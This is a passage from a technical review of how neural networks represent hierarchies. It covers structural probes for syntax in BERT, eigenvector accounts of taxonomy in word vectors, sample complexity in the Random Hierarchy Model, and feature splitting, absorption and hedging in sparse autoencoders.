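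This comparison is slightly uneven because the network that supplied the lines had learned from 60,000 images with exact line labels, so even a classifier that saw only 100 characters benefited from those labels. But both classifiers received the same help, so the result still shows where the capsule network's disadvantage lies.

Another SynDaCaTE task tests whether a model can link each part to its whole. The model receives a shuffled list of lines from one to three characters and, for each line, must output the class and pose of the character it belongs to. This requires the model to assign every line to the right character as well as identify which characters are present.

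A transformer designed for unordered sets assigned parts to wholes with less than a tenth of the other models' error, provided it had at least two layers of attention. Doubling the width of a one-layer version did not compensate, and Levi and van der Wilk leave the reason to future work. Their experiment shows that a network can compute which part belongs to which whole. But they gave it exact lines and trained it on the correct assignments, so we cannot conclude that a network trained on photographs learns to do the same.

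### Parse trees in word vectors

The specific link is easier to test in sentences, because linguists have annotated large collections of them with trees. Studies of language models often use dependency trees, which connect words directly instead of grouping them into labelled phrases. Every word except the root depends on one other word, its head. The tree still records phrases, because a phrase is a word together with all the words below it.

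Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such trees in ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018. Take the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" stands next to "was", but the tree links "was" to "chef", and the path from "was" to "store" has four links. The structural probe looks for a matrix B that makes distances between word vectors match these path lengths. For a sentence of n words, the average mismatch is

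$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big|\,\|B\mathbf h_i-B\mathbf h_j\|^2-d_{ij}\,\Big|$$

Here **h**ᵢ is the model's vector for word i, and dᵢⱼ is the number of links between words i and j in the annotated tree. Training adjusts B to minimize the total mismatch over all annotated sentences and leaves the language model unchanged.

The squared distance suits a tree because the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add up. Suppose B places "was" at (0, 0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "ran" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "was" is 1 for "chef" and 4 for "store", matching the number of steps between the words in the tree.

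For a new sentence, the researcher computes all the distances and builds a tree from them. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes the procedure, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the word closest to any word already in the tree. This gives the links but not their direction. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) explains that a second probe is needed to tell which of two linked words is the head. That probe fits the squared length of each transformed vector to the word's depth in the tree.

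The usual score, called the undirected unlabeled attachment score, is the share of annotated links that the recovered tree contains. The chef sentence has 11 words and therefore 10 links, so a tree with eight of them scores 80%. On English newspaper text, BERT's larger version scored about 82% and ELMo 77%. Linking each word to the next scored 49%, and the probe reached about 60% on an untrained network that combined ELMo's basic word vectors at random. Much of the score therefore doesn't require learned syntax, but this leaves BERT's further 22 percentage points unexplained.

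Unlike Network Dissection and the test on animal parts, the structural probe tests specific links, such as the one between a particular verb and its subject. The annotators' conventions still affect the result. Another common scheme attaches "store" directly to "ran" and treats "to" as dependent on "store", which changes the distances between words in the same sentence.

### Whether the structure is in the probe or the model

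The probe learns B from annotated sentences, so some of the structure might come from the probe and not from the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task, which is similar to the shuffled-label baseline. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to memorise these labels. A probe is selective if it does much better on the real task than on the control.

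Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes and small neural networks were about equally accurate at predicting parts of speech. The neural networks were much better at learning random labels, so their accuracy on the real ones is weaker evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang also designed a similar control for links between words. The structural probe is a single linear map, so it has less capacity to memorise, and the untrained network provides a further baseline for it.

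A probe can pass these checks and still rely on something simpler than grammar. Pablo Diego-Simón and colleagues reported in 2025 that the structural probe's score depends on the distance between words, and that the probe tends to link nearby words whether or not they are grammatically related. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that the 2025 study did not separate this effect by grammatical relation. This matters because "the" almost always stands close to its noun, while a verb can be far from its subject.

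The same objection applies to the most detailed recent result, which concerns how the tree develops from layer to layer. *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (2021) recounts earlier work which found that the seventh of 12 layers in BERT's smaller version gives the best trees. *Derivational Probing* follows the tree through successive layers and finds that BERT builds it from the bottom up, with small phrases appearing before the links that join them into a sentence. We would expect this order if the model combined parts into wholes. But small phrases consist of neighbouring words, so a probe that favours neighbours could produce some of this order by itself.

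These results also come mainly from small models. The 2026 paper runs its main analysis on BERT and repeats it on four other models, the largest of which is GPT-J, a 2021 model with six billion parameters.

Sentences in which other nouns separate a subject from its verb are a better test, because linking words that are near each other in the sentence would then connect the verb to the wrong noun. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the original study, Hewitt shows four such sentences with a growing number of plural nouns between subject and verb. The probe still placed the singular subject close to its verb, and largely did so even when he made the verb plural. But four sentences are only an illustration, and the recovered trees contained other errors, such as linking "the" to a verb.

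A researcher could test whether BERT uses these distances by moving the verb's vector towards one of the other nouns and checking whether the model then prefers a plural verb.

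## Mathematical accounts of how hierarchy passes from data to representation

In language models, the vectors for related concepts lie close together, and the distances between them roughly follow WordNet. Mathematical models can show whether training data alone could produce this arrangement or whether a network needs some special mechanism for hierarchy. The basic idea only takes four animals. Suppose that each animal has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its sibling and 0.25 to the animals on the other side of the tree:

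| | Owl | Sparrow | Trout | Salmon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Owl | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sparrow | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Salmon | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of four numbers that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the matrix. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. For example, multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (1, 1, −1, −1) again, so the eigenvalue is 1. The four eigenvectors follow the tree from top to bottom:

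| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Meaning |
|---|---:|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | What all four share |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | Birds against fish |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | Owl against sparrow |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | Trout against salmon |

We can turn these into a vector for each animal by scaling every eigenvector to length 1, multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue and reading off that animal's entries. The owl becomes (0.71, 0.5, 0.5, 0), the sparrow (0.71, 0.5, −0.5, 0) and the trout (0.71, −0.5, 0, 0.5). The dot products of these vectors are the similarities in the table. If a network has room for only two numbers per animal, keeping the first two preserves the similarities best. The owl and the sparrow then have the same vector, which still differs from that of the fish.

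Broad splits also come first in data that do not form a tree. If four items lie on a chain and similarity halves with each step, the eigenvalues are 2.09, 1, 0.54 and 0.38, and the second eigenvector again separates the first two items from the last two. The third eigenvector contrasts the two end items with the two middle items, whereas in the tree it contrasts two siblings.

### Why broad distinctions come first in training

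Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed that a simple network can also learn these splits in order, from broad to narrow. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties, such as "can fly". It is linear, so it only multiplies the input **x** by two weight matrices in turn:

$$\hat{\mathbf y}=W^2W^1\mathbf x$$

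Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark and petals, respectively). A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast between items with the properties that go with it, and the singular value s measures the mode's strength. Here the contrasts are the same as for the four animals above. Up to a common scale, their strengths are √7 ≈ 2.65 for what all four items share, √3 ≈ 1.73 for animals against plants, and 1 for each pair of siblings.

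Let a be the strength that the network has learned for one mode so far. If the weights start small, and the input vectors for different items are uncorrelated, each mode grows separately:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

Here τ sets the unit of time. The factor a appears because the update to each weight matrix is proportional to the other matrix. While both are small, learning is slow, and it then speeds up until a gets close to s. A mode that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of its final strength after a time of about

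$$t=\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

With ε = 0.01, this gives 2.1τ for the common part, 3.0τ for animals against plants and 4.6τ for the sibling pairs. In a network with a single weight matrix, all modes approach their final strengths at the same relative rate, so there is no such order. At t = 2τ, both networks have learned 86% of the contrast between animals and plants, but the network with two matrices has learned only 36% of the contrast between canary and salmon, compared with 86% for the network with one.

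The delay causes temporary mistakes. A network that has learned only the first two modes outputs the average of the canary's and the salmon's properties for both, so it gives "a salmon can fly" a value of one half. Saxe and colleagues connect such errors to the false beliefs that children hold for long periods and then suddenly revise. They also compare their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

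The derivation explains the order of learning, but it starts from a table of properties that someone has already written. Canaries and salmon fall in the same group because the table lists shared properties for them, such as "moves". The theory also assumes that a canary's input is no more like a salmon's than like a rose's, which would not hold for photographs. Any function a linear network computes with two matrices could be computed with one, so the theory does not cover features that need several nonlinear steps.

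Language models learn from text rather than from lists of properties. In *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, Huebner and Willits (2018) trained small recurrent networks to predict the next word in five million words of speech to children up to the age of three, and concluded that the networks learned abstract and structured knowledge. A theory for such networks has to start from how words occur together.

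### Co-occurrence and distance in WordNet

Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart developed a theory of this kind in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Their starting point is that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. "Tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism", for instance, after allowing for how common each word is. They measure this with a matrix M*:

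$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were independent. The entry is 0 for independent words and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as they would by chance. It lies between −2 and 2.

Nava and Wyart counted pairs of words up to 16 positions apart in the English Wikipedia of November 2023, giving more weight to closer pairs. They used 11,735 WordNet nouns, each with one assigned meaning. For each distance from zero to six links, they sampled 5,000 pairs and averaged M*. The average fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted the curve f(d) = 1.967e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links. We can convert the curve back into approximate rates of co-occurrence:

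| Links apart | Example | M* on the curve | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Owl and bird | 0.57 | 1.80 |
| 2 | Owl and sparrow, or owl and animal | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| 3 | Sparrow and the parent of fish | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | Owl and trout | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The examples use a tree in which owl and sparrow are under bird, trout and salmon are under fish, and bird and fish are under animal. In the third row, the parent is "fish", which is three links from sparrow.

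For pairs more than three links apart, the average excess over chance is tiny, and individual pairs vary around that average. M* also fell with distance among pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same depth, so the decline is not just a result of nearby pairs sharing a more specific ancestor.

### From co-occurrence to coarse and fine splits

Word2vec is an older method that learns one vector per word from co-occurrence. Its vectors can be approximated from the leading eigenvectors of M*, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, as in the example of the four animals. Nava and Wyart therefore asked what the eigenvectors look like if M* depends only on distance in a tree. They proved two theorems for a binary tree in which every node, including the upper ones, is a word.

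The first theorem describes the shape of the eigenvectors. Some have the same value for all words at the same depth. Each of the others belongs to one branching point, with equal and opposite values at corresponding words on its two sides and zeros everywhere else. This follows from symmetry, because a word outside the branching point's subtree is equally far from corresponding words on the two sides, so their contributions cancel.

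The second theorem orders the eigenvalues, provided that f is positive and falls with distance. The largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector with positive values for every word, which represents what all the words share. Among the splits, the leading eigenvalue of a taller subtree is at least as large as that of a shorter one, because the matrix that describes splits in the taller subtree contains the matrix for the shorter one.

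We can apply the fitted curve to a seven-word hierarchy in which organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. The largest eigenvalues are about 3.5 for the common part, 2.7 for plants against animals, and 1.8 for each of the two finer splits. The next is 1.7, for a contrast between levels of the hierarchy, so small fluctuations in real text could easily mix this contrast with the finer splits.

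For this reason, Nava and Wyart compared groups of eigenvectors instead of single ones. They sampled binary trees of depth 3, which contain 15 words, and calculated the matrix of dot products between the words' vectors. If the columns of U are the first k eigenvectors of this matrix, and those of V are the first k that the theory predicts, the alignment is

$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2$$

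The double bars with the subscript F denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two groups span the same space, and k/15 on average for random directions. Nava and Wyart tested both the vectors calculated from the Wikipedia counts and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the language model that Park and colleagues had studied. Both sets aligned with the theory much better than vectors shuffled among all the words. They also aligned better than a stricter baseline that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree.

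These baselines show that words lie roughly where the tree predicts, but not that a tree fits better than another shape. The g(2) between the tree of four animals and the chain of four items is 0.94, whereas random directions would score 0.5. The two shapes can differ more when the tree is larger.

### Whether the geometry needs a special mechanism

Park and colleagues started from the requirement that a vector change one concept without disturbing others, and derived that a parent's vector is at right angles to the step from parent to child. Nava and Wyart got nearly the same angles without a language model, by applying Park and colleagues' method to vectors built from the fitted curve f(d). The cosines between parent vectors and steps were close to 0, and moved away from 0 when Nava and Wyart assigned parents at random. They concluded that the angles need not reflect a mechanism specific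 to hierarchy.

This is a good argument against treating right angles as evidence for such a mechanism. However, the curve takes distances in WordNet as its input, so these vectors contain the taxonomy by construction. The experiment shows that similarities falling with distance in a tree are enough to produce the angles. To show that raw co-occurrence is enough, someone would have to apply the same method to the vectors calculated directly from the Wikipedia counts.

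The result also covers only part of what a language model represents:

- The main results concern unembedding vectors, which are the same in every sentence. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the alignment was still above the baselines but much weaker. The input there was a single word, such as "Animal", so this test did not involve context either.
- Each word had one meaning. The theory does not cover how a model uses context to tell a flying bat from a baseball bat.
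- Each concept had one parent, chosen to make the path to the root as long as possible. For "dog", this keeps "canine" and drops "domestic animal".
- Only 21 words in WordNet had enough suitable descendants for a binary tree of depth 3. With depth 2 there were 144, and most of them, but not all, scored above the stricter baseline. The proofs do not apply exactly to irregular trees, and most of WordNet is irregular.

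However, replacing the exponential curve with a power law made little difference to the alignment. The alignment also held without whitening, which the right angles reported by Park and colleagues require.

Even a complete explanation of the geometry would not rule out a mechanism that uses it. Only interventions like those of Sakata and colleagues can test whether such a mechanism exists.

A taxonomy may also come from sources other than word co-occurrence. *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* reports that image classifiers arranged objects in a hierarchy much like WordNet's, although they were trained without information about how the objects were related. Peterson and colleagues found no clear hierarchy in a classifier with narrow labels, so the result may depend on the network or on how researchers measure hierarchy. Where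 image classifiers do form such a hierarchy, it more likely comes from visual similarity than from text. The eigenvalue argument applies to both text and images, because it requires only that similarity falls with distance in the tree.

### How deep networks learn which strings are equivalent

Pairwise similarity explains how a network might group owls with sparrows. Learning how parts make up wholes is a different problem, because the same part can vary in appearance and its meaning depends on context. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied this problem with the Random Hierarchy Model, in which random rules expand a class label, level by level, into a string of symbols. The network receives the strings and their classes as training data, but not the hidden variables at the levels in between.

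The tiny grammar described earlier shows how a network can find the hidden variables. Its strings consist of two pairs of letters, and each hidden symbol can produce two different pairs, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms. If we count how often each class occurs with each first pair, synonyms have identical counts:

| First pair | Hidden symbol | Class a | Class b | Class c |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
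| gh or ig | d | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| hh or gi | e | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| hi or ih | f | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A learner can therefore put gh and ig in one group without knowing the rules. Replacing every pair with the name of its group shortens each string from four symbols to two. The learner can then look up which class produces each combination. In a deeper grammar, it repeats the grouping at every level.

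The learner needs enough examples to tell these percentages apart. In larger grammars, each level mixes m alternative rules, which weakens the link between the visible symbols and the class. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks deeper than the grammar needed about

$$P^{*}\simeq n_c\,m^{L}$$

examples, where n_c is the number of classes and L the number of levels. They defined P* as the smallest training set that brought the error below a tenth of the error from guessing. Suppose that there are 8 classes, 8 symbols per level, 8 rules per symbol and 2 symbols per rule. With three levels, a deep network needs about 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible strings. With four levels, it needs about 32,768 out of 280 trillion.

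Two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible strings. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so these networks quickly become impractical as strings get longer. But the main experiment with two-layer networks varied vocabulary size and used strings of only four symbols, so the growth with length comes from the formula, not from tests on long strings.

Depth alone is not enough. Deep networks also needed an exponential number of examples when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in a "lazy" regime, in which a network fits the data without learning new features. To check what successful networks had learned, they swapped synonyms in the input and measured the effect on layer k:

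$$S_k=\frac{\big\langle\lVert f_k(\mathbf x)-f_k(\mathbf x')\rVert^2\big\rangle}{\big\langle\lVert f_k(\mathbf x)-f_k(\mathbf y)\rVert^2\big\rangle}$$

Here f_k is the layer's representation, **x**′ is **x** with its synonyms swapped, **y** is an unrelated string, and the angle brackets denote averages. A score of 0 means that swapping synonyms doesn't change the representation, and a score of 1 means that it changes the representation as much as replacing the whole string. From the second layer on, the score for the lowest-level synonyms fell towards 0 at about the same number of examples, n_c m^L, at which the network learned to classify. This is direct evidence that the representation follows the hidden variables, which are known exactly in this setting.

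Whether a network learns the hierarchy also depends on the statistics of the rules. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, point out that some choices of rules remove the correlations between visible symbols and the class. Learning then becomes virtually impossible for long strings, although the data are just as hierarchical. The representation comes to reflect the hierarchy only because small pieces of the string carry some information about the whole.

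### Proofs and varying trees

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the formula for deep networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. Previously, the formula rested on experiments and an approximate calculation. In their proof, a convolutional network with L layers can learn the model from about m^L examples, with a correction to the exponent that becomes relatively small. They train the network one layer at a time. This works because the class label is correlated with the lowest-level groups even before the higher layers have learned anything, and because fitting those correlations gives synonyms similar representations that the next layer can use.

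The proof by Ren and colleagues covers a network built for the problem. They assume that the designer knows how many symbols each rule produces, so that every layer can combine the right ones. Unlike this network, most networks have all their layers trained at once. The proof does not show that shallow networks must fail, which remains a conjecture.

Readers of real sentences have to work out how the words are grouped, a problem that disappears when the groups are known in advance. In a sentence that begins "The complex houses", "houses" may be a noun or a verb, and the grouping depends on which it is. Parley and colleagues therefore let each rule produce either two or three symbols. Sentences of the same length can then have different trees, and the same three symbols may come from one rule or from parts of two.

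Their learning algorithm counts how often pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols occur with each class, and groups those with similar counts. It then applies the inferred rules to find possible symbols at the next level, and repeats the process. Some of these symbols are false, but correlations at higher levels help to rule them out. The number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of rules and the size of the vocabulary. In experiments, the number of examples that convolutional networks and transformers needed grew as predicted.

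This is closer to language than a fixed tree, but every symbol in a sentence is still the same number of levels below the root. In "The owl ruffled its feathers", by contrast, "feathers" is deeper in the parse tree than "owl". The networks also learned from sentences with class labels, which language models do not normally have.

### Learning from hidden text or from a network's own representations

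Language models learn by predicting missing or upcoming tokens. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a token gives only weak information about hidden variables high in the tree, because many rules separate them. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) estimated that this kind of training needs about vm^(L+1) examples, where v is the number of symbols per level. They then asked what happens if a network predicts its own representations instead.

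Once the learner has grouped the visible pairs, it can treat the groups as new symbols and predict one from its neighbours. The same number of rules now separates what it sees from what it predicts at every level, so the problem never gets harder. Korchinski and colleagues proved that a clustering algorithm of this kind needs about vm³ examples at any depth, apart from logarithmic factors. With 8 classes, 8 symbols per level and 4 rules per symbol, the formulas give:

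| Levels | Class labels | Missing tokens | Own representations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 512 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 5 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 512 |
| 7 | 131,072 | 524,288 | 512 |

These numbers show how the requirements grow but omit constant factors, so they do not predict the size of an actual training set. Without class labels, the method can recover only the levels below the classes. It then needs a small number of labelled examples to learn which combinations belong to which class.

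The proof assumes that different hidden symbols predict clearly different neighbours, which is not true of every grammar. In the tiny grammar above, a first pair from d and a first pair from f are both followed by d or e with equal probability, so they cannot be distinguished by what follows them. Such coincidences are unlikely in large random grammars.

Korchinski and colleagues also tested data2vec, a 2022 training method in which one copy of a network receives a masked input and predicts the representations that a slowly updated copy computes from the full input. They varied m in grammars with four levels and found that the number of examples needed grew as m to the power of about 2.8, close to the predicted 3. For transformers of the same size trained to predict masked tokens, the number grew as m to the power of 5, as predicted. Data2vec also learned similar representations for synonyms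 at all three hidden levels, although its design includes no hierarchy.

All these tests used artificial strings with a fixed tree and unambiguous rules, so they do not show how much data the method would save on real text. Korchinski and colleagues suggest training data2vec and an otherwise identical next-token predictor on increasing amounts of data. They expect a large difference when data are scarce and similar representations when data are plentiful.

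## Why sparse autoencoders lose general concepts

If a language model's vectors for birds share a component, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could give that component its own latent, which would fire on every bird. Trained SAEs often lack such a latent or have one that misses some birds. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire in some cases where a more specific latent fires instead.

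### Feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported splitting in a language model with a single layer. They trained SAEs of several sizes on the activations of its 512 neurons. One example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits:

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents specific to base64 |
|---:|---|
| 512 | One, which fires on all base64 text |
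| 4,096 | Three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, one for base64 that encodes readable text |
| 16,384 | Many more |

The three latents in the middle row together cover roughly the same text as the latent above them. The split between letters and digits also matches a difference in the model's predictions. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to come before another digit.

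Latents for words in technical writing split in a similar way. The smallest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The largest of the three has a latent for "the" in texts about machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. When Bricken and colleagues linked latents with similar activations across dictionary sizes, the links did not form a tree, because some latents merged while others split.

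Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to find. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with two latents for words that begin with L, one for upper case and one for lower case. Combining them gives a general L detector. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still appears to work.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

In the toy SAE described earlier, the bird latent and the owl latent both fired on an owl because the dictionary was fixed. If training can change the dictionary, a different solution has a lower loss.

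Let **p** be the bird direction and **c** the direction that sets owls apart from other birds. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. An owl has the representation **p** + **c**, and any other bird has **p**. If owls make up 20% of the birds, two SAEs can rebuild every bird exactly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary vectors | **p** and **c** | **p** and **p** + **c** |
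| Encoder rows | **p** and **c** | **p** − **c** and **c** |
| Activations on other birds | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on owls | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Active latents per bird | 0.8·1 + 0.2·2 = 1.2 | 1.0 |

The encoder row **p** − **c** switches the bird latent off for owls:

$$(\mathbf p-\mathbf c)\cdot(\mathbf p+\mathbf c)=1-1=0$$

The owl latent then supplies the bird direction as well as its own. Both SAEs have zero reconstruction error, so a rule that favours fewer active latents favours absorption.

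The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations, is also lower with absorption. Many SAEs keep their dictionary vectors at length 1, because longer vectors would lower the penalty by allowing smaller activations. The vector **p** + **c** has length √2, so it has to shrink to (**p** + **c**)/√2, and its activation has to grow to √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty for an owl is therefore 1.41 with absorption and 2 with separate latents. Averaged over all birds, the penalties are 1.08 and 1.2.

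Training can reach absorption in small steps. Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs that absorb only a share δ of the parent, with the encoder row **p** − δ**c** for the parent and the dictionary vector **c** + δ**p** for the child. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ between 0 and 1. If we keep the dictionary vectors at length 1, the cost of an owl is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. More absorption is always cheaper, but this comparison covers only SAEs of this form, and does not prove that training ends up at one of them.

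### Absorption in toy models

To see what SAEs learn in training, Chanin and colleagues built data from four concepts whose directions were at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. One concept was present in 25% of inputs, and each of the others in 5%. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered each of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts occur only with the common one, so that it was present in 20% of the inputs containing the common concept. The SAE learned the absorbed solution for this pair and still recovered the other two concepts.

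When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's activation when both occurred fell from 1 to 0.67 instead of to 0, which the researchers call partial absorption. A variant that limits the number of active latents instead of using a penalty also showed absorption. Merging two concepts into one latent leaves room under the limit for another concept, which improves the reconstruction.

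In a harder setting, training may not find either solution. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained 200 SAEs on 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight concepts present at once. The share of possible parent-child pairs that were nested ranged from none to all. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but no SAE recovered all the concepts, and none had a latent that met the criterion for merging two of them. The SAEs' activations were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true concepts.

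These results show that SAEs do not always learn the solution that has the lowest loss in theory. However, the SAEs also failed when no concepts were nested, so the experiment provides little evidence about how nesting affects an SAE that otherwise works.

### The first-letter test

Researchers don't have a list of the true concepts in a language model, but they can label a word's spelling exactly. The word "short" always begins with S, so "begins with S" is a parent concept of "short". Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 language model, a few examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's representation of that word and looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe.

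One SAE with about 16,000 latents had a latent for words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. The S latent did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly. A latent specific to "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent usually did, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

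Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S direction from that latent's vector. The model's representation of "short" therefore contained the S direction, and the model used it to answer, but the SAE's general latent failed to capture it.

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues used four steps:

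1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one, and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step treats separate latents for "L" and "l" as splitting and not as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fire.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active latent lowers the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
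4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers applied this test to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and many levels of sparsity. They also trained their own SAEs on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per input. It differed greatly between letters but showed no clear trend across layers.

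The metric probably underestimates absorption. It misses words where several latents share the parent's direction and words where the main latent fires only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information from the word to the position where it gives its answer. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, although they argue that a range of values would work about as well. More fundamentally, first letters are a single, unusual family of concepts, so the measured rates may not apply to concepts such as birds and owls.

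### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated concepts.

Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the birds and owls above and uses the same vector to encode and decode. If that vector is **p**, the SAE reconstructs birds that aren't owls perfectly but misses **c** on every owl, and the average squared error is 0.20. If the vector is 0.97**p** + 0.23**c**, the error is 0.05 on other birds and 0.55 on owls, which averages 0.15. The mixture gives a better reconstruction even though it is a less accurate bird direction.

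In this example, the child's share of the vector is 24% of the parent's. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data in which the child also occurred in 20% of the parent's cases, and found that the child's share was about a quarter of the parent's. Raising the sparsity penalty did not help, because the latent fires equally often whether or not the child is mixed in.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
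|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each concept | Too few |
| Effect on the parent's encoder row | Subtracts the child | Adds the child |
| Effect on the parent's dictionary vector | None | Adds the child |
| Relation required | A hierarchy, or nearly one | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's dictionary vector should move along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement relative to an SAE trained for equally long without the extra latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

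Hedging occurred at every width tested on Gemma-2-2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below. In one case, a single added latent came to fire on stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that links a page to stylesheets and other files. The latent for a general concept seems to have lost a component that belonged to a more specific one.

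Changing an SAE's width alone therefore cannot solve both absorption and hedging. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy for absorption, but they contain small dictionaries, which are more prone to hedging.

### Is splitting a defect or a trace of hierarchy?

Some researchers see splitting and absorption as faults of the training objective. *C²R* (2026), for example, adds a term to the loss to reduce both. The best evidence for this view is that sparsity can produce specific latents even when the data have no hierarchy.

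*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes that combine freely. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. "Blue" then appears to have split into three children, but "square" has split too, and neither concept is a kind of the other.

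Leask and colleagues found similar combinations in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. Some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in smaller ones, and a latent for Einstein broke down into components such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Other latents in the larger dictionaries captured information that the smaller ones had missed, so a larger dictionary does more than divide existing concepts.

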